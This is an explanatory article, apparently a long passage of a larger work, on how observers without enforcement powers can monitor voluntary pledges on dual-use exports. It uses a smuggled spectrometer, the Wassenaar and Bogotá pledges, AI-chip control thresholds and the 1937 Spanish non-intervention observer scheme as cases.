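# Monitoring shipments of dual-use goods under a voluntary pledge without enforcement powers

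## Voluntary pledges, dual-use goods and the powers of an observer

Governments often agree not to sell sensitive goods to certain buyers. Some of these agreements are legally binding, such as treaties and embargoes that the UN Security Council makes mandatory. A voluntary pledge is a joint promise by governments that is not legally binding and carries no penalty for breach. The governments that join a pledge are its signatories, even if they signed no document. Many pledges cover dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, electronics and the processors that run AI models. Somebody then has to find out whether the goods are still being shipped. An observer is a person or body that collects and reports facts about shipments but cannot seize or block them or punish anyone. Examples include a monitor appointed by the signatories and a researcher who reads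 customs data.

What an observer can find out depends on the documents a shipment produces and who keeps them. The easiest way to understand those documents is to follow one shipment.

### One shipment, from seller to user

In August 2023 a mass spectrometer, a laboratory instrument that identifies chemicals by the mass of their molecules, left Los Angeles by air and went to Moscow without the government export licence that US law required. It was worth more than $600,000. In *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*, Sean Maher (2024) reconstructed the route from the emails of Kirill Gordei, a Florida freight forwarder (a business that arranges transport for other people's cargo). Maher was an agent of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports and investigates illegal ones. In September 2026, Diaz (2026) reported in *Businessman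 from Broward Found Guilty of Illegally Exporting Scientific Equipment to Russia* that a Boston jury had found Gordei guilty.

The paper trail should have begun with a licence application. An applicant names the end user and describes the goods in the terms of a control list, which defines sensitive goods by their technical properties. US regulations define the end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the goods, and they exclude forwarding agents and other intermediaries. With an application on file, the Bureau could have stopped the sale by refusing a licence. Nobody applied, so the Bureau, which had the clearest power to refuse, had nothing to review.

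The seller, a company in San Diego, knew what it had sold and that a company in Uzbekistan had paid for it. It too could have declined, as sellers sometimes do. One American supplier turned away an Estonian buyer who was on a US blacklist, and the buyer ordered again days later under a false name, according to ERR News' *Estonian citizen in US pleads guilty to procuring electronics for Russia*. In the spectrometer case, the buyer's contact in Moscow told Gordei to keep the San Diego seller out of the documents. The contact sent an invoice in the name of a company in Ithaca, New York, then replaced it with one from a company in New Jersey "as a precaution to avoid verification", and later cut the price on it from $687,889 to $47,889. Neither company had sold anything. When Maher finally asked, the Ithaca firm's compliance coordinator said that the forger had misspelt the coordinator's surname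 and that the firm's real papers are signed in blue ink. A phone call to the firm would have exposed the invoice if anyone had held a copy and had a reason to call.

Next came the customs declaration, which the exporter or an agent files electronically with the US government. It covers the parties, the goods, their value, any licence and the customs code, which classifies the goods. Under the US export clearance rules, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 758*, these filings are used to compile trade statistics and enforce export controls. The filing for the spectrometer went in on 25 August, a day before the flight. It gave the right customs code, declared that the goods needed no licence, and named the Uzbek company as ultimate consignee, the final recipient. Federal agents could have opened, detained or seized the crate, or forbidden the airline to load it, but they had one day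 to notice a declaration that looked ordinary. The declaration did not name Gordei's firm. The Bureau's *Order Temporarily Denying Export Privileges* (2025) states that Gordei usually hired an unrelated American forwarder to handle the export, which kept the firm's name out of the government's records.

A carrier also issues its own document, a bill of lading for sea freight or an air waybill for air freight, which records who sends the cargo and who may collect it. The spectrometer had two air waybills. The house waybill was to name the supposed seller and the Uzbek company. The master waybill ran from a forwarder in Massachusetts to a forwarder in Turkey, so anyone at the airline who looked only at the master saw one freight company sending a box to another. When there is an export licence, US rules require these documents to agree with it and forbid issuing a waybill for delivery outside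 the countries it names. The spectrometer had no licence to compare them with. The Bureau can also order a carrier, even one abroad, to unload a shipment or bring it back, but only if someone at the Bureau suspects something while the cargo is still moving.

The aircraft reached Frankfurt, and the cargo went on to Istanbul on 28 August. This is transshipment, the passage of goods through a third country on the way to their destination, which is routine and mostly lawful. German and Turkish customs officers could have held the crate under their own laws while it was in their countries. In Turkey the forwarder received a new invoice, under which the Uzbek company sold the instrument to a firm in Moscow, and a waybill from a Russian airline. The shipment then became a diversion, the movement of goods to a user or place other than the one declared or permitted. The Turkish forwarder now had the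 papers for both legs and could have refused the second. A forwarder in the United States, for example, flagged a shipment of light aircraft on discovering that the named recipient was registered in Moscow, according to prosecutors cited in The Moscow Times' January 2026 report on the exporter's sentencing.

According to customs data that the Bureau later obtained, the instrument was imported into Russia on about 13 September 2023. The Moscow consignee had the same address as the chemical company that had arranged the purchase, and the Bureau thought the consignee was probably a front. Only the people in that building can see how the instrument is used now. Maher dates the start of the investigation to the same month.

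The evidence existed all along the route, but it was scattered among a seller, two forwarders, the airlines and the customs services of four countries. Hardly anyone except the people lying had enough of it to recognise the lie. An observer with no right to demand any of these papers is worse placed than any of those parties, except that the observer can try to compare the papers, which nobody in the chain had a reason to do.

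### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

In this case the Bureau gathered records, concluded from them that Gordei had broken the rules, and barred Gordei from dealing in American exports while prosecutors took the case to court. These are three different jobs, but they are easy to confuse because one agency did them all.

Edward Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, follows arms controllers in separating monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring is gathering data that bear on a promise. Verification is a judgement, which Ifft places at the political level, on whether a party is keeping that promise. Enforcement supplies the incentives and sanctions. Michael Brzoska, a German peace researcher writing in 2010 for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, holds that anyone can monitor but only an actor with a legally defined role can verify. On his definition hardly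 anyone can verify a voluntary pledge, because no law gives anyone that role. Ifft's usage fits pledges better, since any signatory can look at the facts and decide that another has broken its word, whatever it can then do about it.

Under a pledge, observers usually do the monitoring and signatories do the judging, each for itself or together in a meeting. Signatories can't enforce the pledge against each other. Each government can still prosecute its own smugglers under its own export law, as the United States did with Gordei, but no one can stop a shipment that another signatory's government has allowed.

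Under a voluntary pledge, an observer can only ask questions, look where it is permitted to, compare what it learns, and publish. Even observers of binding embargoes often have few other powers. The UN's expert panels, small teams that investigate breaches of Security Council arms embargoes, cannot issue search warrants or compel testimony, as UNIDIR notes, and governments under suspicion have often avoided them. The panels have settled for standards of proof closer to a journalist's than a judge's. Still, the panel on Angola named a sitting president and a former one as violators in 2000. The observers whom European governments put on ships bound for Spain in 1937 also had no power to stop a cargo.

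Observers may see enough to report a breach, but they can seldom certify that there was none, because a shipment that broke the pledge may have gone through a port that nobody was watching. Ifft warns that if people push this point too far they will never settle any question of compliance, but the limit is real. The UN panels documented many violations but could not tell whether they had found most of them or only a few.

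### Why governments choose a pledge

The most common reason governments choose a voluntary pledge is speed. A pledge that is only politically binding is easier to negotiate and spares governments what Ifft calls "bruising ratification battles in parliaments". The United States and the Soviet Union handled sea-launched cruise missiles this way alongside the START treaty on nuclear arms, because they wanted some predictability about those weapons without a long-term legal constraint. Mario Oyarzabal (2024), a member of the UN's International Law Commission, attributes the growing use of non-binding agreements to their flexibility.

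Sovereignty is another reason states make voluntary pledges. States claim the right to decide what their own export controls contain, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) points out that those decisions also serve foreign-policy and economic aims. A government that will not let foreigners overrule its licensing office can still promise to run that office in a certain way. Governments that could never agree on how to punish a violation, or on who should decide that one has occurred, can still agree on a list of goods if the pledge leaves out penalties.

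Signatories of a voluntary pledge give up, first of all, a legal claim, because they have no treaty breach to allege if another signatory breaks it. Their position is much the same as when the Security Council merely calls on states to stop selling arms, as it has done a few times, which creates no legal duty to stop. A pledge may still have some legal effect. Mathias Forteau, who leads the International Law Commission's work on non-binding agreements, has written that their not being binding does not mean "that they do not produce any legal effect", in a passage quoted by the Russian law centre ICLRC. The Commission is still working out what follows from that. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, told its members that its drafting committee had provisionally adopted five draft conclusions in 2026.

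The larger loss for an observer is access. Ifft notes that negotiators tend to think politically binding deals do not need rigorous verification. A text they draft on that assumption is unlikely to give anyone the right to see a waybill or visit a warehouse. A pledge is also easy to neglect, because a government that tires of it can send fewer people to meetings without the public withdrawal that a treaty would require. In March 2025, according to SIPRI, the US Commerce Department reportedly placed restrictions on its staff travelling to meetings of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main non-binding group for conventional arms and dual-use goods.

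A mandatory UN arms embargo obliges every member state to have national rules that can carry it out, and those rules allow customs officers to hold a shipment. A voluntary pledge leaves each signatory to decide whether to write such rules. If a signatory does not, an observer may photograph a shipment, but customs officers have no grounds to hold it. The advantage of binding rules is limited, however, because they fail too. The UN had 14 mandatory arms embargoes in force during 2025, and SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* found clear evidence of arms reaching embargoed destinations in Libya and Yemen. When the Security Council requires states to report on how they apply an embargo, only about 60 do so on average, by Brzoska's count.

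### Why dual-use goods are harder to watch than weapons

Even weapons shipments are hard to monitor. Governments disagree about what counts as a weapon (Switzerland does not class its training aircraft as arms, though they could be used for ground attack), and dealers forge the end-user certificates in which a buyer states where the arms will stay. But observers still have a good deal of evidence to use. Exporting weapons generally requires a licence, and in many countries only a few offices, such as a defence ministry's procurement branch, may sign the certificate. Some weapons are visible in transit, and most end up in an army's stores and may later be seen in combat.

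Dual-use goods give an observer little evidence of a breach. SIPRI describes them as items designed for civilian purposes that can also help in developing, producing or using arms, so their main use is normally civilian and most of the trade is lawful. A photograph of a mass spectrometer in an embargoed country shows only laboratory equipment, whereas a photograph of a tank there would suggest a breach. The customs code doesn't settle much either, because it covers a whole class of instruments, while the control list covers only those with a certain level of performance.

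Whether a dual-use item is innocent usually depends on its user, and the user can be ambiguous too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Eleview International Inc., Oleg Nayandin, and Vitaliy Borisenko* describes telecommunications switches that a Virginia forwarder sent to Kazakhstan, knowing or ignoring signs that they were for a Russian company that supplied both the security service and ordinary consumers. The country on the label may be no more informative than the goods. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the same forwarder sent more than $3.4 million worth of goods to Finland, a destination unlikely to raise suspicion, with Russian postal tracking numbers hidden under the pallet coverings. AI chips raise the same difficulty, and the Justice Department has charged three people over an alleged scheme to divert American AI technology to China.

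Lawful shipments can so outnumber diversions that even a good test flags mostly lawful trade, and improving the test only partly solves this. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 shipments of a dual-use item leave the signatories' ports in a year and 100 of them are diversions. Suppose also that an observer's test catches 90 per cent of the diversions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the lawful shipments as breaches. The test produces 90 correct alerts and 495 false alarms, so about 85 per cent of the flagged shipments are lawful. A customs service can check all 585 by opening the boxes or contacting the companies involved. An observer without those powers has to publish a suspicion that is probably mistaken, keep quiet, or find a second source of evidence that narrows the list.

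Two questions run through this subject. The first is how much an observer without enforcement powers can establish from signatories' reports, people on the spot and outside records. The second is whether signatories will keep their word, since each loses sales by doing so and can only partly see whether its competitors are keeping theirs. Some governments have responded by making their promise conditional on what the others do, and it is not obvious whether that strengthens a pledge or gives everyone a way out of it.

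## What signatories promise and what they report about their own exports

An observer can show that a signatory broke a pledge only if the signatories first settled what would break it. They have to decide which goods the pledge covers, which destinations or users it rules out, and who must act, because a promise about a country's own exporters does not apply to a foreign ship that calls at its ports. They also need a start date, a rule for contracts signed before that date, and a written list of exceptions. If they leave any of this open, a government whose shipment comes to light can reply that the pledge never covered it, and no court will decide who is right.

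Two existing pledges have nearly opposite gaps. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement define the goods precisely, with limits in watts and nanometres, but don't ban exports to any destination. The joint statement that governments signed in Bogotá in July 2025 names one destination but doesn't define the dual-use goods it covers.

### Wassenaar: a precise list and no forbidden buyer

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 governments that coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Thirty-three of them founded it in 1996 to succeed CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western governments had restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. Its basic text is the Initial Elements, which the secretariat reprinted with later amendments in *Basic Documents* (2015).

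Members promise to control every item on two lists, one for munitions and one for dual-use goods. The dual-use list has nine categories, from special materials to aerospace. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), speaking as head of the small secretariat in Vienna, called the lists "a public good" open to any interested country. An outsider can therefore look up what a member has promised to control, which is more than most pledges allow. The one reservation is a footnote in which Russia and Ukraine state that they regard the list as a reference to help in selecting goods.

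Controlling an item means requiring a licence to export it. The Initial Elements make the decision to grant or refuse that licence "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". Members also state that the Arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states. They commit themselves to "maximum restraint" where the risks are greatest, particularly in regions at war, but each government judges the risks for itself. They also promise not to impede good-faith civil trade or any state's right to arm in self-defence. Most of the reasons a government would give for a sale fall under one of these two protections.

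Governments make the promise, and it affects exporters only through national law. It has applied since 1 November 1996, when members began using the new lists and exchanging information. Few actions could be called a breach. A member would break the promise by letting a listed item leave without requiring a licence, or by failing to send a report it had agreed to send, but it could hardly do so by approving a sale. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, points out that Wassenaar's members lack the power CoCom's members had to veto each other's exports.

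### Bogotá: one destination and undefined goods

The Bogotá text came out of a July 2025 conference convened by The Hague Group, a bloc of governments launched that January with the stated goal of holding Israel accountable under international law. More than 30 countries sent representatives and twelve signed: five from Latin America and the Caribbean (Colombia, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines), three from Africa (South Africa, Namibia and Libya) and four from Asia (Malaysia, Indonesia, Oman and Iraq). In The Hague Group's *Joint Statement on the Conclusion of the Emergency Conference on Palestine* (2025), the signatories call Israel's actions in Gaza genocide, a charge Israel rejects. They also invoke a 2024 advisory opinion by the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, on Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territory.

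Three of their six measures concern shipments. The signatories pledge to prevent the transfer of arms, munitions, military fuel, related equipment and dual-use items to Israel. They also pledge to bar ships from their ports where there is a clear risk that the ships are carrying such goods to Israel, to stop ships that fly their flags from carrying the goods there, and to remove offenders from their registers.

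The destination is clear, and the text covers exporters, ports and flag states (the countries where ships are registered), a wider scope than Wassenaar's. But the signatories attached no list of dual-use items. Whether a lathe or a network switch counts as dual-use depends on each government's own control list, if it has one, and South Africa is the only one of the twelve that belongs to Wassenaar. In *What does the Bogota Declaration Mean for Corporations?*, Hammouri and Yap, both lawyers, welcome the measures but regret that the signatories did not explicitly mention military goods that reach Israel through other states. A component that a signatory's factory sells to an American aircraft maker might end up in Israel without anyone having clearly broken the pledge.

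The flag clause is also weak in practice because a ship's flag is often not that of its owner's country. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, for example, registers foreign-owned ships. An owner who loses one flag can look for another, real or false. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) describes a network, under US sanctions since November 2026, that allegedly sold unauthorized registrations in the names of several countries, including landlocked Eswatini.

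The signatories set no standard of evidence for the "clear risk" test and did not settle whose assessment counts. European arms-export rules use the same phrase for the risk that a buyer will misuse weapons, but a licensing officer has an application and some time to study it, while a harbour master has a cargo manifest and a ship waiting to berth that night. One port could turn a ship away on the strength of a press report, another could admit the same ship a week later, and both governments could maintain that they had applied the test.

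The largest exception is in the sentence introducing the measures, which are "to be adopted based on states' domestic legal and legislative frameworks". Hammouri and Yap treat domestic law as the means of keeping the promise. In their view, the Court's opinion already obliges states not to help maintain the occupation, and the statement begins to set out what that requires. A government that wanted more latitude could instead read the words as limiting its obligation to what its current laws allow, and the text does not rule this out. The signatories also set no date for the measures to begin and made no provision for existing contracts. The only deadline is for other states to endorse the statement. The text says they must do so before 20 September 2025, though Gamba (2025), in *Colombia summit*, reported that it would stay open until 28 September.

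There is little record of implementation. In September 2025 the foreign ministers of Colombia and South Africa, as co-chairs, said in The Hague Group's *Chair's Statement* (2025) that states had halted arms transfers, blocked weapons shipments and ceased energy exports over the past year. They named no state and gave no dates or quantities. Gamba names some measures, but Spain's port ban and Colombia's suspension of coal exports both date from 2024, before the statement, and Spain didn't sign it. At the closing press conference Namibia's justice minister, Fillemon Wise Immanuel, asked for "a multilateral implementation strategy", and the group planned to meet again to evaluate progress.

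None of this shows that the signatories have failed to act. They did not promise to report on shipments, so observers have no official account to check. A year without sales to Israel is also no evidence that the pledge had any effect if the country sold nothing there before. This may apply to Iraq and Libya, which noted under the text that they do not recognise Israel.

### One chip, two classifications

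Even with a precise control list, an observer would not know what to look for in trade records, because control lists depend on performance thresholds that customs codes do not include.

The EU's control list, which builds on Wassenaar's, rates data-centre chips by total processing performance, which is roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each. By Nvidia's published figures, its A100 chip, introduced in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. That was too low for the EU's entry for such chips, which used to start at 6,000. On 20 November 2026 the EU added a lower band, which National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) sets out. The band covers data-centre chips that score at least 1,600 and have a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is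 the score divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. The A100's silicon measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.04, just high enough for the list to cover it.

Customs officers classify both the A100 and the microcontroller in a washing machine under 8542.31, the code for processors and controllers in the Harmonized System, the scheme of goods codes that customs services share. If the A100 is mounted in a server, the server goes under heading 8471, along with office computers. Countries add further digits to these codes, but those digits rarely if ever correspond to a performance threshold. An observer who has only the totals for 8542.31 cannot tell a crate of A100s from a container of washing-machine parts, except perhaps by the price per unit, and declared prices can be false, as the spectrometer's invoice shows.

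The A100's customs code stayed the same when EU licensing rules changed on 20 November, so identical entries in the trade statistics may record a sale that needed no EU licence in October and one that did in December. On the same day, the EU raised the general power threshold for one class of single-mode industrial laser from 1 to 2 kilowatts. Many 1.2-kilowatt machines came off the control list as a result, but the customs data don't show the change.

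Governments could write narrower customs codes, and occasionally they do, but the process can take years, while control lists change every year. The World Customs Organization has been preparing codes for vaccines so that health authorities can track them in trade. The WTO's *Committee on Market Access marks 30th anniversary amid trade tensions* gives 1 January 2028 as the date when customs services will start using them, years after the pandemic made the need obvious.

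### What Wassenaar members report, and to whom

Wassenaar members agreed to report to each other on what they sell and what they refuse to sell. A government usually learns of a sensitive export from the licence application, so where it lets exporters ship without applying, it has to ask them what they shipped. The United States did this by requiring exporters to report certain sensitive shipments bound for countries outside Wassenaar, according to an archived Commerce Department page, *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*.

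The information the government then passes on depends on the goods. Members have marked some items on the dual-use list as sensitive and a smaller group as very sensitive.

| Goods | Sales refused | Sales approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dual-use items | Totals, twice a year | No regular report |
| Sensitive and very sensitive items | Each refusal separately, preferably within 30 days and at most 60 | Totals, twice a year |
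| Major weapons and small arms | No set procedure | Deliveries every six months, with quantity, recipient and usually the model |

The most useful of these documents is the individual denial notice. It gives the item's control list number, a short description and the quantity, along with the names and addresses of the intermediaries and the end user, the stated end use, and the reason for refusal. A licensing officer in another country can use these details to recognise a later order from the same buyer. The six-monthly totals for approved sensitive sales give only the exporting country, the item, the quantity and the country of destination, so they do not identify the buyer.

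A denial notice does not oblige other members to refuse the same sale. Some groups of exporters have a no-undercut rule, a promise either not to make a sale that a fellow member has refused or to consult that member first. Wassenaar's members promise only to tell the others, within 60 days after issuing the licence, that they approved a sensitive sale which another member had refused in the past three years.

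Members also report only on goods going to countries outside the group, and Russia and Turkey are both members. The text would therefore not require the United States to notify other members if it refused a licence for a buyer in Moscow. For the spectrometer that went to Moscow through Istanbul, the only reportable country on the route was Uzbekistan, which someone had falsely listed on the papers.

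The reports go only to other members, who treat them as "privileged diplomatic communications" and also keep confidential their discussions of the information and what they do with it. The public gets the control lists, a set of non-binding guidelines and a short annual statement from the chair. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members had "continued to exchange information" on transfers, but it gives no count of refusals or undercut sales and does not identify the members that sent in reports. One reason for the secrecy is that a published refusal would warn the buyer and might expose how officials came to suspect it. But the secrecy also means that only other governments can check a Wassenaar member's reports, and the Initial Elements give them no procedure for disputing one beyond asking for more information through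 diplomatic channels.

### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The UN General Assembly created a more open system in 1991, the Register of Conventional Arms. Each year the UN invites every member to report the major weapons it exported and imported in the previous calendar year, in categories such as battle tanks, warships and combat aircraft, and publishes the replies. Wassenaar's members borrowed these categories for their own reports on arms deliveries, but they report twice a year.

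The Register doesn't cover dual-use goods, so it can't be used to track them, but it does provide three decades of evidence on how long governments keep reporting when nobody can make them. By the UN's count, 126 governments reported for 2001, the highest number so far. The figure fell below 100 for 2007, and by the late 2010s it was usually under 70, out of 193 UN members. Much of the fall came from governments that had nothing to declare and stopped filing reports saying so. As a result, a missing report could mean either that a country had no trade to declare or that it did not want to disclose it.

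Europe was an exception for a time. Saferworld, a British peace organisation, found that all 27 EU members gave the Register at least some data, although only 18 published their own national reports, some of them sparse.

Reporting is incomplete even where it is a legal duty. The Arms Trade Treaty (2013) requires its parties to file annual reports on their arms exports and imports, but SIPRI still found significant gaps in 2025. In August 2026 the EU told the treaty's members that reporting remained low, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for arms trade transparency, backing global solutions to reporting failures* (2026).

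### Blocked updates to the list

Wassenaar's lists are its strongest feature, but they have been falling out of date. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can keep a new item off. Russia has been doing so since 2022, and according to SIPRI it has blocked several major proposals. In its *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024), the European Commission wrote only that Russia "is reported to" have blocked important controls on emerging technologies, citing testimony to a US Senate committee. Members keep their deliberations confidential, so outsiders learn of vetoes mostly from people who choose to talk about them. The chair's 2025 statement covers changes to the entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes but not the proposals that failed.

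Governments responded by controlling the items on their own. The United States restricted advanced chips in October 2022, and Japan restricted chipmaking equipment the following May. Several EU countries published national lists in 2023. EU law lets one member state require licences for goods on another's list, and Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports the latest collection of these lists. The Commission worried that separate national lists would mean an exporter needed a licence in one member state but not in another.

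The EU's own common list was harder to change, because the Commission can add only items that member states have committed themselves to control under international arrangements. The member states got around this by making the commitment without Russia. On 23 May 2025 they told the Commission that they had all accepted further controls "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", in the words of a European Commission memorandum (2025). The first such items, including quantum computers and very powerful chips, joined the EU list that November. The UK planned similar entries from 16 December 2025, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025), and Norway copies the EU list into its own rules. The lower band that covered the A100 belongs to a second batch. The EU's ban on selling dual-use goods to Russia refers to the same list, so it automatically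 covers every item added this way.

Adopting new rules at home has worked fairly well for keeping controls current, and Wassenaar helped because members had already discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing there. This approach is worse for monitoring. Members have to send denial notices only for items on Wassenaar's lists, so a member that refuses to sell a chip controlled only by the EU may tell the others but doesn't have to. An observer also has to know whose list applied on the day of shipment before deciding whether an unlicensed export was a breach.

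### What self-reports can and cannot show

Governments' own reports are still useful. Where exporters and importers both report, as they do to the Register, an observer can compare the two accounts and ask about any differences. The same comparison using customs data is called mirror statistics. When a country that reported every year stops, observers have reason to ask why. Reports also show changes in policy, such as when a government stops approving exports to one destination or begins licensing exports that its partners refuse.

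Each of these signs has innocent explanations. An official who compiled the figures may have left. The Arms Trade Treaty working paper *National level Measures to Facilitate Compliance with International Reporting Obligations Commitments* recommends training additional staff in case this happens. A government may also withhold lawful transfers for security reasons, as the EU acknowledges some of its members do with arms for Ukraine. Two countries' figures can differ because a shipment left in December and arrived in January. A discrepancy is therefore a reason to ask for an explanation, but usually not enough to support an accusation.

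Self-reports omit exports that the government does not know about. Saferworld notes that a state which does not regulate arms brokers has no brokering licences to report. Smuggling is the clearest example. Nobody applied for a licence to export the spectrometer, so the United States had no refusal to notify and no approval to count, and it could have filed honest returns for 2023 that left the spectrometer out.

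A false end user is worse in one respect, because it puts an error into the record. If the buyers had applied for a licence in the Uzbek company's name and received it, any American report would have shown a spectrometer going to Uzbekistan, and every official who handled the figure would have reported it in good faith. Denial notices don't help much either, since a refused buyer can come back under another name, as the Estonian buyer did within days. To correct the entry, somebody would have had to see the crate in Istanbul or the second set of papers waiting for it there.

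## Observers at ports and on ships: Spain in 1937

In April 1937 a committee of European governments began putting observers on merchant ships bound for Spain to watch the cargo being unloaded. The Spanish Civil War had begun the previous July, when army officers, soon led by General Francisco Franco, rose against the elected government of the Spanish Republic. Germany and Italy armed Franco, and the Soviet Union armed the Republic, even though all three had promised in August 1936, along with two dozen other European governments, to ban exports of arms, munitions, war material, aircraft and warships to Spain.

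European governments made their non-intervention promises in separate letters, several of them conditional on what other governments did, and never signed a common text. They set up a committee in London, usually called the Non-Intervention Committee, to exchange information. *Dokumente zur Politik der Nichteinmischung in Spanien* (Merkatz, 1938) collects the letters and the Committee's main decisions. Portugal at first objected to having a committee, arguing that no state had given up the right to judge for itself how it was keeping its promise.

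At first the Committee waited for complaints. Under its rules of September 1936, it considered complaints only from member governments, and the chairman then asked the accused government for an explanation. Newspapers and dockworkers with evidence could not submit complaints. Neither could the Spanish Republic, which was not a member, so the Soviet government took up the Republic's complaints as its own.

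By the end of 1936 the Committee had a plan to place observers at Spain's ports and frontier crossings, which needed the consent of both Spanish sides. In mid-January the Soviet foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, wrote that Franco's side had not agreed to it even in principle. The governments then designed a scheme that based the observers outside Spain, and adopted it in a resolution of 8 March 1937. Its stated purpose was "ascertaining whether the Agreement is being observed".

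### The parts of the scheme

The International Board for Non-Intervention in Spain ran the observation from London. Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union each named a member, and Poland, Greece and Norway also had seats, according to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates. The chairman was a Dutch vice-admiral, van Dulm, and the secretary was a British official, Francis Hemming. The Board could settle administrative questions but had to send any question of principle to the full Committee.

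On land, the resolution provided for 130 observers on the frontier between France and Spain and five at Gibraltar. They could enter railway premises at any time, look for arms there, ask the authorities for a consignment's papers and examine travellers' passports. Portugal refused to accept international observers, so Britain attached observers of its own to its embassy in Lisbon and paid four-fifths of their cost.

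The largest group, 550 observers, was assigned to ships. Every merchant ship entitled to fly a member's flag had to call at an observation port on its way to Spain and take observers aboard. The main ports were the Downs (an anchorage off the coast of Kent) or Dover, Cherbourg, Lisbon, Gibraltar, Marseilles, Palermo and Madeira. The governments estimated that the land and sea observers would cost £834,000 in a full year and paid for them from a common fund.

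Four navies were to check that ships had stopped at a port to take on observers. They divided the Spanish coast into zones reaching ten nautical miles out, and each navy paid for its own patrol.

| Coast | Patrolled by | Mostly held in spring 1937 by |
|---|---|---|
| North, from the French frontier to Cape Busto | Britain | The Republic |
| North-west, from Cape Busto to Portugal | France | Franco |
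| South, from Portugal to Cape de Gata | Britain | Franco |
| South-east, from Cape de Gata to Cape Oropesa | Germany | The Republic |
| East, from Cape Oropesa to the French frontier | Italy | The Republic |
| Spanish Morocco | France | Franco |
| Ibiza and Majorca | France | Franco |
| Minorca | Italy | The Republic |

Germany and Italy, which were arming Franco, patrolled only the Republic's coasts. The Soviet Union, which was arming the Republic, had given up its claim to take part in the patrol. The division made some sense, because Germany and Italy had every reason to report arms landing at Valencia or Barcelona. But nobody could check the German and Italian warships themselves. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told the Commons in March that the scheme included no neutral observers on the patrolling warships (Hansard, 1937).

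### One voyage, from Rotterdam to Seville

Suppose that in May 1937 a Dutch steamer was taking general cargo from Rotterdam to Seville, which Franco held. The Netherlands was a member of the Non-Intervention Committee, so its government had to order Dutch shipmasters to comply. Britain did the same for its own ships through the *Merchant Shipping (Spanish Frontiers Observation) Act* (1937). A ship coming from a port north of Dover had to stop at Dover or the Downs.

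At the port, the local administrator had four hours to send two or more observers aboard, or one if the ship was small, empty or carrying bulk cargo. If no observer was free, the master received a certificate to that effect and could sail on without one. The administrator sent the names of the ship and its observers to the Board, which passed them to the patrolling governments.

The observers lived aboard in the same conditions as ship's officers, and the common fund paid for their meals. During the voyage they could ask the master about the cargo for Spain, read its papers, and question the passengers and crew in the presence of the master or another officer. They had no right to open the cargo until the crew started unloading it.

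In August, *The Spectator* (1937) described how a British destroyer might intercept a steamer within ten miles of the Spanish coast. The destroyer's officers asked whether an observer was on board and checked the observer's number against a list. Under the resolution, they could also order the steamer to stop, board it, and read its registration and clearance papers. A ship carrying observers flew a special pennant, but the navies were not to accept the pennant as proof.

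The navies had no right to search ships. If the steamer had skipped the observation port, the naval officer could only warn the master that going on to Seville unobserved would be an offence under Dutch law. If the master went on anyway, the officer reported it to the British government, which informed the Committee and the Dutch government so that a Dutch court could take up the case.

In Seville the observers watched the unloading. They could have the master open any package being unloaded if they had reasonable grounds to suspect it. If they found rifles, the master was supposed to keep the rifles on board, because the member governments had agreed to order their shipmasters not to land arms that an observer had found. If the master landed them anyway, the observers could not hold the rifles or the ship. The observers also had to make sure that nobody who had gone ashore stayed behind,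 because the governments had extended the pledge to foreign volunteers in February.

After leaving Spain, the steamer dropped the observers off at a convenient port, and they gave a written report to the nearest administrator. The report went to the Board and then to the Committee. The Dutch government was expected to prosecute and to tell the Board what penalty followed. By that time, Franco's army would have had the rifles for days, if not weeks.

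Lord Plymouth, the British chairman of the Committee, said that the Board's staff had no executive powers at all. The Spectator compared them to school prefects, who can only report naughty boys to a master. The staff's reports went to the offender's own government, which might have arranged the shipment.

### The ways around

The scheme covered only merchant ships entitled to fly a member's flag, so the easiest way to avoid the observers was to fly a non-member's flag. According to The Spectator, a warship could do "absolutely nothing" when a ship it had intercepted ran up the Spanish flag. In July 1937 the Labour MP Seymour Cocks asked Eden what the *Marqués de Comillas* had landed at Cadiz in May and whether it had carried poison gas. According to Hansard, Eden replied that the ship was Spanish and therefore not subject to supervision, and that the Board had received no reports about it.

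Ships could also avoid observation by flying the flag of a country outside the pledge. Cocks also asked about the *Amalienborg*, which had allegedly carried arms from Hamburg under another name. Eden confirmed that the ship had been bought from a Danish company and put on the Panamanian register in April, the month observation began. It no longer flew a European flag, so again the Board had no reports. Eden acknowledged that arms were reaching Spain on ships of non-member countries, but warned the House not to assume that only one side was benefiting.

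The resolution also exempted warships from observation, so a member could legally send its own navy into a Spanish port without an observer aboard. The scheme had no section on air traffic, and The Spectator noted that Germany and Italy could send arms by air through Sardinia and the Balearic Islands "with the greatest of ease". The Committee had studied air traffic in January, but in July the British government was still proposing to consider it further.

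The governments dealt with an early form of the dual-use problem by leaving such goods out of the pledge. They had banned only arms and war material, so observers had no grounds to report a cargo of petrol, though Franco's tanks needed petrol as much as shells.

### What "no prohibited cargoes" meant

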